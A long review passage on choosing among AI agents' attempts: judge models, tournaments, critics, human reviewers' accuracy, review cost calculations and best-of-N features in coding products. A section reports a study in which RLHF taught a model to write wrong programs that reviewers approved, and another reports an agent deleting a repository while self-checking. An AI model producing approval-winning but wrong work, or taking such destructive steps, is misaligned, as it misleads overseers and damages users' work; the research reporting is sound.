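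They illustrate the effect with a task in which an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. One attempt compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. The other skipped this check and was wrong. Over 100 judgements, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and gave the two the same score 88 times. Averaging on the same five-point scale gave 69 right choices and 31 wrong ones, and the 20-step scale gave 77 and 23. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would have made it right about 56 times.

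The method then averages over repeated judgements, usually eight, and over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Going from one judgement to 16 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. Any one criterion gave 75% to 76%, and all three together gave 78.3%, so more than a fifth of the comparisons were still wrong. Kwok and colleagues attribute the small gains from further repetition to errors that recur on the harder examples, the same bias that limited self-judging.

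A tournament uses these scores to choose an attempt. The system arranges the attempts in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any position bias in the judge. The attempts that do best become pivots. The system compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another, then submits the attempt with the highest average result.

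Each comparison splits one win between two attempts. If R_A and R_B are their average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, attempt A gets 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))) of a win and B gets the rest. A lead of 0.2 gives A 0.55 of a win. With N attempts and k pivots, the tournament takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 attempts and three pivots, that is 74 comparisons, compared with 190 for all pairs. For five attempts, the tournament saves at most one comparison.

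Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge on two coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Oracle | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, the gain is about three more tasks out of a possible eight. The SWE-bench result is weaker than it looks, because 76.1% is the average of the three models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, fixed 76.8% of the bugs alone, so adding two more models and a judge gained 1.4 points, or seven bugs in 500.

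Kwok and colleagues also tried the method on MedAgentBench, in which an agent retrieves patient information, looks up guidelines and uses tools in a simulated health-record system. Choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%. Automatic checkers for such tasks are expensive to build, so a general judge would be especially useful there. The selected attempt still failed on more than a quarter of the tasks, and in a clinic those failures could harm patients.

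### Why one outside judge helped and another did not

Kwok and colleagues found that using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge gave GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, better results than no selection. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 judged the attempts of weaker models and generally did worse than those models did when judging their own. The two studies used different baselines, so an outside judge could be better than no selection and still worse than the model that made the attempts.

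The scoring method probably matters too, because Li and colleagues' measure favours lenient judges. Suppose a strict judge would rate right attempts 6 out of 10 and wrong ones 3, but approves only attempts it rates above 7. It would score zero on that measure, even though it would always choose a right attempt over a wrong one in a tournament.

The judging also differed. Kwok and colleagues compared attempts side by side, using repeated judgements and separate criteria, while Li and colleagues asked for a verdict on each attempt alone. Much of Kwok and colleagues' evidence comes from command-line work, where the record often shows whether a program ran properly. Li and colleagues' average includes web search and customer service, where the record may offer less proof of success. Testing both judges on the same attempts, with the same procedure, would show which of these differences matters.

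### Tournaments over short summaries

The record of a coding attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, much of it repeated output and dead ends. Kim and colleagues had a model write a short summary of each attempt, covering its diagnosis, decisions, progress and failures. The model then compared 16 summaries in pairs, voting eight times on each pair, and the winners advanced until one attempt remained after four rounds. The same model made the attempts, wrote the summaries and voted, so this is self-selection.

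Comparing summaries worked better than comparing full records for both models tested, on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tournament raised accuracy from 67.4% to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified, recovering 39% of the headroom, and from 40.6% to 54.6% on Terminal-Bench, recovering 53%. Kim and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench is easier to judge because commands and their output appear in the attempts, while SWE-bench patches must pass tests that the judge can't read.

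Comparing attempts in pairs also worked better than comparing them in groups of four, eight or sixteen. But the earlier *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found that comparing a whole list at once was the best of its methods. The SCORPIO method of Buvanesh and colleagues compared solutions in groups of four, so the best group size is not settled.

The choices became harder as the tournament went on. When Claude Opus 4.5 compared a right and a wrong attempt on SWE-bench Verified, it chose correctly 69% of the time in the first round and 56% in the last. If only one of the 16 attempts is right, that attempt has to win all four rounds. At the accuracies measured in each round, this would happen about 16% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

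Kim and colleagues then used the tournament to choose advice for new attempts. They gave the four best summaries to the model, which made 16 new attempts from a fresh start, and a second tournament chose among these. Opus's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.0% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench. It found solutions to five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed in all 16 original attempts.

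Opus's new SWE-bench attempts succeeded 99.2% of the time when all four summaries came from successful attempts, and 0.1% of the time when none did. Most of this difference could come from the difficulty of the bugs, since easy bugs tend to produce both good summaries and good new attempts. Comparing random and selected summaries on the same 100 bugs is a fairer test of the value of choosing well. Sonnet's average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 75.1% with four random summaries and to 78.1% with four selected ones.

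Bad advice can also spread. After the first round, the number of bugs that Opus failed to fix in any attempt rose from 73 to 94 out of 500, which lowered coverage from 85.4% to 81.2%.

### Critics that send work back for repair

A critic examines one attempt and reports its faults to the agent, which then tries to fix them. If the warehouse had only attempts 1, 3 and 4, any selector would have to submit a wrong patch. A critic could run attempt 3 on an order of 20, find the empty box and report it, and the agent could then correct the patch. However, the agent may break something that worked while making a repair, a risk that selection avoids.

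In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent, using seven models, 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Some designs only told the agent to check its own work, at the start or through reminders along the way. Others intervened when the agent tried to finish, by asking for another check or telling it that its work was not accepted. In the last four, a separate critic reviewed the work.

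| Type of check | Designs | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 points | −1.1 to 3.9 points | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 points | −0.3 to 3.6 points | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Self-checking at the end | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 when the system rejects the work |
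| Review by a critic | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.13 to 1.25 on Terminal-Bench, 1.00 to 1.04 on SWE-bench |

The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model than most of those it reviewed. It started without the agent's earlier conversation. In every design it received the task and the agent's changes, and in two it also received the full record of the attempt. It could run its own checks in the same workspace but couldn't change the agent's work. The cost figures include the agent's repairs.

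On one task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python, and the result passed all of the agent's own checks. The critic then tried a calculation that went below zero, and the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original record format leaves out. The agent fixed the error. The critic had found an input that the agent had not tried, much like an order of 20 for the box bug.

Self-checking sometimes caused failures. Without added instructions, Qwen3.7-Max passed a task that involved setting up a code repository. When told to verify its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, lost part of the setup and failed.

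The effect of review varied widely between models. On SWE-bench Verified, review raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's accuracy by 14 to 21 points, while one review design lowered GLM-5.2's by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell in 5 of the 56 combinations of model, benchmark and review design. The experiments used tasks of mixed difficulty, chosen partly to leave room for improvement, so the gains might be smaller on the full benchmarks.

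Because tests can't check everything an agent makes, Zhang and colleagues built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as making a playable game or an interactive chart of sales data. Raters from a company data team compared each result with one made without added checks, not knowing which was which. They judged both how the results worked and how they looked.

Review by a critic produced a net preference (comparisons won minus comparisons lost) of 13.2 to 23.8 points. Instructions and reminders each scored −3.2, and self-checking at the end scored 2.7. Giving critics more information about an attempt didn't always improve their reviews. They did better here when they saw only the task and the changes than when they also saw the full record, but the full record helped on Terminal-Bench and had mixed results on SWE-bench.

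More review improved accuracy on Terminal-Bench, with diminishing gains. Average accuracy rose from 56.8% without review to 62.7% with one critic. It reached 65.8% with four critics working independently and 66.1% with four successive rounds of review. Four critics cost 1.33 times as much in total as one.

### One reviewed attempt or several unreviewed ones

Review seems to work best when an attempt is nearly right and the critic can demonstrate its fault. A fresh attempt seems more useful when the agent started from a wrong idea, because repairs may never remove it. Some failures call for neither review nor a fresh attempt. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) found that most first-run failures came from weak reasoning, not from visible flaws that a checking tool would catch. A stronger model or more reasoning effort prevented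 them.

Review has a cost advantage when the budget is small, because 1.25 times the cost of one attempt won't pay for a second. The comparison gets harder at about twice the cost, which would pay for two attempts but little selection. Zhang and colleagues measured their gains against a single unreviewed attempt, so their results don't show how well two or three attempts with a good selector would have done for the same money.

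The other experiments allow a rough estimate of when choosing between two attempts would match the gain from critics. A selector can improve on a random choice only if one attempt is right and the other wrong. On those tasks, a selector that is correct 78% of the time, as Kwok and colleagues' judge was, gains 28 points over a random choice. Four critics raised accuracy by 9 points over unreviewed attempts, at about 1.5 to 1.7 times the cost. To match that gain, exactly one of the two attempts would have to be right on 32% of tasks.

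In Kim and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, no model had a mix of successes and failures on more than 38 of the 88 tasks. Even if the 16 attempts had split evenly on all 38, two attempts drawn at random would have differed on only 23% of the 88 tasks. Choosing between two attempts would then gain at most 6.5 points, less than the four critics gained. With a perfect selector, the gain could reach 11.5 points, and two attempts might do better than the critics. These numbers come from different models and task sets, so they only suggest that the better choice depends on how accurate the selector is.

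Several attempts can also cost more than they are worth. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that making three attempts with Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench raised its score by 4.8 points and cost $91.65. A single run by a stronger proprietary model cost $65 and scored higher. Shortening the record that each agent carries forward cut the price of three attempts to $58.01, so whether they are worth the money can depend on the agent's software.

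Each further attempt also adds less than the one before. Liu and colleagues prove that with independent attempts, progress in Elo points grows with the logarithm of computing power, so going from one attempt to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100.

The closest experiment at a fixed budget tested teamwork instead of review. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of 12 long tasks, such as writing formal proofs and fast graphics-processor code. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested one. A verifier could score every result, so the experiment does not show whether the teams would keep their advantage if a fallible judge had to choose among their results.

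## Experiments with human reviewers

A person who reviews an agent's work is also a verifier, with a true positive rate, a false positive rate and a cost. The warehouse manager might see three boxes for the customer's 25 items in attempt 3 and approve it, just as a test that checked only that order would.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people check finished runs of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with free use of the web and about five minutes per answer. With the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots, they judged 73% of the answers correctly. A second display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Accuracy with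 this display was 77%, and the average time to catch a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds to 230.

The published averages imply that reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were more accurate with the new display only because they rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the ordinary display. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the ordinary display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

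Reviewers using the ordinary display had a false positive rate of 46% and a true positive rate of 92%, so their approval only doubles the odds that an output is correct. For an agent that is right 30% of the time, the precision ceiling would be 46%. Twelve people are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but other experiments also find that reviewers miss a large share of errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

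In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also with twelve people, reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong, such as by reading a price from the wrong page. Reviewers did worse with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognizing 39% of wrong answers as wrong, than with a list of requirements, where they recognized 65%, although the tasks differed between the two.

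People who check an agent's work more carefully seem to judge it more accurately. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) grouped participants by how they reviewed an agent's run. Of the 10 who looked only at the final output, 1 judged the run correctly, compared with 4 of the 8 who also looked at the workflow and 17 of the 23 who compared different sources or reran a step. The participants chose how to review, so the careful ones may also have been more skilled.

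Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In three live X-ray experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the person on the team caught between 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. These often took scientific judgement or a look at the plots to notice.

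People also miss errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses by AI agents had major flaws, with three reviewers for each analysis. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a company that hires one such reviewer might well get a different verdict from a second.

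### Outputs trained to win approval

Training can make a model's errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve.

For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests. They chose this stand-in because reviewers in a pilot had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The correlation between this reward and reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one reviewer's verdicts and another's.

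Ten students with Python experience then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Training the model raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many programs were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

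The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests, and their tangled code was harder to check by reading. A version trained on actual correctness misled reviewers far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

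These were small models from 2023, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But submitting the attempt a reviewer likes best has a weaker form of the same problem, because it favours errors the reviewer tends to miss.

### When a model's critique helps

A model could help the reviewer by pointing out faults, and its criticisms can be good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, a reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The danger is in how people respond to incorrect criticisms and verdicts.

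*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of an AI's help separately to see which ones mislead. In ten experiments with about 72 people each, participants judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. On the 280 sentences where the AI assistant was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations selected by the AI raised people's accuracy on these sentences to 73.3%.

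People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with quotations did not do significantly better overall than people without help. Their accuracy reached 86% when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

In a later round, the same pool of reviewers had improved with practice, and quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy overall.

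In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a model that they knew was right most of the time but not always. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they questioned it, but they would have done better by copying the model's own answers, which were right 75% of the time.

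Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues also showed people two opposing AI arguments, and this didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of help for people reporting illegal online content. Conventional explanations justified the AI's recommendation, while "evaluative" help set out evidence for weighing the options. When the AI was right, accuracy was 86.7% with conventional explanations and 82.0% with evaluative help, but the difference was not reliable. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell less with evaluative help. The AI's errors did the most harm when its suggestion was almost right.

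A verdict can also stop people from admitting they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by researchers from three French and Italian universities, in which people trusted wrong AI answers. With the AI's advice, the share who answered "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

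Help finding evidence is most valuable when there is too much to read. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, had an AI research system's work written up as a paper and planted errors in it. Eight people had an hour each to find them. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four, who also had the system's saved records and an audit agent that could search them, found an average of 3.50.

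Those reviewers had more information as well as AI help, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They also had to judge the agent's claims. One reviewer disputed an error the agent had reported, pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. This group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. Some of the other 19 may have been real errors that nobody planted.

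*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is a larger study, concerning rulings that courts make when a defendant doesn't respond. Across 204 paired results, an assistant that cited passages in the case documents raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. With a citation, reviewers can check a verdict instead of having to either trust or ignore it.

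### What only the requester knows

One task for Magentic-UI was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. No test or judge model could have identified which one each person wanted. Other participants changed their requests after seeing part of the result, for instance by adding dishes after seeing the menu.

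A person can therefore give feedback on correctness, meaning whether an output meets the request, or on preference, meaning which output they would rather have. Someone else can check correctness, but the person is the authority on their own preference, even if the reasons are hard to state. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five were enough. The output was incorrect because the request was to "find all", but it was acceptable to the participant.

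Treating preferences as evidence of correctness is risky. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people made 96 comparisons between pairs of answers. They had no preference in 39 cases. In the other 57, they chose the answer that a judge model had scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%. Wen and colleagues trained one of their question-answering models on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two responses. After the training, reviewers judged 70.2% of the model's wrong answers to be correct, up from 46.7%.

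Reviewers who are good at finding ordinary bugs also struggle when requirements are missing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs that violated only the conventions of a particular field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance when both flying hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, but the rule required maintenance when either limit was reached. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the rule was.

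The warehouse might also have such a rule, perhaps that fragile items are packed five to a box. All five patches would be wrong for fragile orders, and comparing them would not reveal the error. If the manager states the rule before the agent starts, one short answer improves every attempt, and the manager doesn't have to reject the patches one by one for the same reason during review.

### When one more review pays

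Each review takes time, even when the attempt turns out to be useless. Let V be the value of a correct result, L the loss from accepting a wrong one and c the cost of a review, and suppose that the attempts themselves cost almost nothing. The reviewer approves a correct output with probability pτ and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Making and reviewing one more attempt pays if

pτV − (1 − p)fL > c

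Suppose a correct patch saves the warehouse's programmer 60 minutes and a review takes 10. For a reviewer who never misjudges a patch, an attempt with a 30% chance of being correct saves 18 minutes on average, which is more than the review takes. An attempt with a 10% chance saves only 6 minutes on average, so the programmer should write the patch by hand.

Now suppose the reviewer approves 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, and that accepting a wrong patch wastes 60 minutes. At p = 0.3, approving correct patches saves an average of 16.2 minutes per patch reviewed, and approving wrong ones wastes 12.6. The net gain of 3.6 minutes is less than the ten minutes the review takes.

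For a reliable agent, the programmer has another option, which is to accept the patch without looking. This is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. With the same values of V, L and c, review is the best choice only in a middle range of p:

| Reviewer | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Working by hand is better below | Accepting unseen is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | p = 17% | p = 83% |
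| The fallible reviewer above | 90% | 30% | p = 39% | p = 67% |
| Rates from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary display | 92% | 46% | p = 45% | p = 60% |
| Rates from *EduPanel* | 90% | 56% | p = 50% | p = 51% |

The last two rows apply rates from other kinds of work to the warehouse, so they are only illustrations. But they show how quickly missed errors can cancel the benefit of a review. If an accepted error wastes ten hours instead of one, a reviewer with the rates in the third row is worth using only when p is between 86% and 95%. Below that range, the reviewer misses too many serious errors.

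A programmer who has no idea what p is for a new task can use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k failures and no success, the expected chance that the next attempt is correct is 1/(k + 2). After three failures, it is one in five, so another perfect review is worth 12 minutes. After four, it is one in six, and the review is worth exactly the 10 minutes it takes. Further failures would lower the value, so even a perfect reviewer should stop after four. This rule yields a correct patch four times in five and takes about two reviews on average.

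A fallible reviewer should give up sooner. If the reviewer approves 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, a single rejection lowers the expected value of p from 50% to 37.5%, just under the 39% needed to make another review worthwhile.

### Saving the reviewer's time

The effort of review matters more as agents produce more work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, who reported that AI-assisted authoring had brought more and larger code changes to review. They said AI review tools improved speed and quality, but those who used the tools didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

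Reviewers may be coping by looking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes. Cleaner code could explain some of the decline, but less attentive reviews probably have a higher false positive rate.

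A shortlist reduces the number of attempts a person has to read, and differences between the attempts can show which parts to check. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages that answered a question. Inconsistencies between passages lowered people's opinion of the AI but improved their understanding of the information, most of all with two passages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

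These experiments used short texts, so they are only indirect evidence that people are better at comparing two agent runs than at judging one. The attempts on a shortlist have to differ in a useful way. Comparing attempts 2 and 3 could lead the manager to the empty box, but attempts 3 and 4 always agree, and the manager may mistake their agreement for confirmation. The manager also needs the option of rejecting both attempts.

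The system can instead abstain, returning the task when no output scores high enough. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trained a small model to score answers to questions about images, based partly on whether the answering model had zoomed in on the relevant part of the image. On V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, OpenAI's o3 got 85.9% right when it answered everything. To keep errors to 5% of submitted answers with this scorer, it could answer only 23.1% of the questions, withholding nearly three quarters of its right answers. With a similar scorer trained only to predict correctness, it could answer almost none.

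Gemini 3 Pro could answer 95.0% of the questions under the same limit, but it was already right on 94.3%, so there were few wrong answers to filter out. Abstention therefore leaves the most work for someone else when a model is unreliable. Setting the cut-off for a given error rate also requires questions with known answers.

The third method sends a person only the cases where the attempts disagree. Jain and colleagues tested it on all 1,918 sentences in their set. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers took the majority verdict and used its share of the votes as the measure of confidence. People took over the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. Combining the two this way raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's quotations.

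By reading 15% of the sentences, people improved on both the AI and their own unaided work. But only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in the sentences they read. The other 125 or so were among the 1,638 sentences on which the AI's votes mostly agreed, so correcting every error in the 280 sentences that people read would have raised accuracy to only 93.5%.

Escalation misses those 125 errors, and the other two methods can also fail when attempts agree on a wrong answer. A reviewer given a shortlist of such attempts would see no difference that reveals the error, and a system that abstains only when its attempts disagree would submit the wrong answer. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed cases at least measures the risk. A sample of 100 of the 1,638 sentences would include about eight errors.

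## How deployed coding agents divide the choice between tests, models and users

Some coding products already let users choose among several attempts. With OpenAI's Codex, a user can send a task to OpenAI's servers and ask for up to four attempts. OpenAI's *Command line options* labels the cloud command experimental and gives the default as one attempt, so users have a choice only if they change the setting.

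When Codex makes more than one attempt, the user chooses among them. OpenAI announced the feature as a way to "quickly explore possible solutions and pick the best approach", in a post quoted on its forum under the title *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. According to Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, as of April 2026 each attempt started from the same code in its own container, the user previewed the patches, and Codex neither scored nor ranked them. A user can write a script that chooses by running tests, but it is easy to get wrong. Vaughan's own example requests four attempts and is meant to keep one that passes, but it applies only one patch and stops if that patch fails.

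The code editor Cursor has a command that sends the same task to several models at once, each working in a separate copy of the project. According to Cursor's *Worktrees*, the command only compares the runs, and the user picks a winner and applies it. Digital Applied's blog says Cursor evaluates the runs and recommends one, but Cursor's page describes no such step. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?* also leaves the decision to the user. Zed's *Multiple Agents, One Editor* likewise leaves it to users, who run different agents side by side in the Zed editor and compare their edits.

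In Mux, a tool from the company Coder, a model chooses among the attempts. If a prompt includes "best of 5", a parent agent launches five others on the same task and waits for them to finish. According to Coder's *Best of N*, it then synthesizes the strongest result. The parent does some shared analysis first, which saves work but could give all five agents the same misconception. Combining patches could also introduce an error. If the parent merged attempts 2 and 3 at the box bug, the resulting code might both round up and add one, so the customer's 25 items would arrive in four boxes instead of three.

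Most of the parallel features in Anthropic's Claude Code divide a job among agents instead of having each agent attempt the whole job. One command splits a large change among 5 to 30 agents. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists no command for making several attempts at one task and picking the best. The closest feature is a script that runs many agents and checks their findings against one another. Anthropic suggests it for research, audits of a whole codebase, or plans drafted from several angles.

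Coding agents often run tests while working on each attempt, before anyone compares the attempts. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model that originally powered Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they passed. If all four attempts on a shortlist have passed the tests the agent could find, rerunning those tests won't separate them, and the user has to choose on other grounds.

### Attempts the user never sees

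Some premium modes run parallel attempts and return one answer. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model in a setting that uses parallel computing power when it answers. OpenAI treats the standard version's safety results as good evidence about Pro, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a Pro version of GPT-5.5's successor but did not explain how it works.

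In Google's Deep Think mode, the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Jack Rae of Google DeepMind, quoted in TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), described parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". The attempts are therefore not independent, and there may be no single point at which the system selects one. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* credits parallel reasoning for benchmark results such as 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. That score is for the whole mode, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having more ideas and how much from choosing well among them.

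None of these descriptions identifies the selector, which could be a vote, a judge model, a trained scorer or some mixture. Users who receive only a finished answer also can't tell whether the attempts behind it agreed, which may matter more to them than how the answer was selected. Jain and colleagues used the split among 50 verdicts to decide which sentences a person should check.

### Benchmark scores that include a selector

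Among large developers, Anthropic has described its selection method most fully, in a methodology note to *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a 2025 model announcement. The model's standard score on SWE-bench Verified, 77.2%, is an average over ten trials with no selection. For a second, "high compute" score, Anthropic had the model attempt each bug several times, discarded patches that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score to 82.0%.

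Anthropic did not use the benchmark's hidden tests to choose, so the 4.8-point gain is a real gain in selection accuracy. The note doesn't give the number of attempts or their coverage, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain this was. Users can copy the regression-test filter, but the scoring model is internal. Even the single attempts included some checking, because Claude was prompted to write its own tests before starting on the bug.

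OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, used a trained scorer, which its developers call a critic. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports a rise of 5.8 points with five attempts. Other published figures look similar but involve no selector at all. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results within four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code:

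| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | What identified the successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 82.0% | Regression tests, then a scoring model |
| OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified | 60.6% | 66.4% | A trained scorer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% | The benchmark's grader |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% | The benchmark's grader |

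The last two rows show coverage, not selection accuracy. OpenAI's announcement also gives each score as the maximum across effort settings. Picking the best setting requires the results, which a user with a new task doesn't have.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers review and then merge or turn down. Maintainers may turn down a patch that passes every test. For the box bug, attempts 2 and 5 are both correct, but a maintainer might well send attempt 5 back because it fills boxes one at a time to reach a number that a single division would give.

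For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. METR concluded that about half of the passing patches would not be merged.

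That figure includes an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. On average, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it.

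Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch whoever wrote it, and that they never approve a bad one. The second assumption inflates the models' results. If maintainers approved one in ten bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%.

Some objections concerned style or the project's conventions. In other cases the patch passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would, which made acceptance harder than in practice. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would usually ask for, and that made acceptance easier. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The models are more than a year old, and METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing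 or shrinking.

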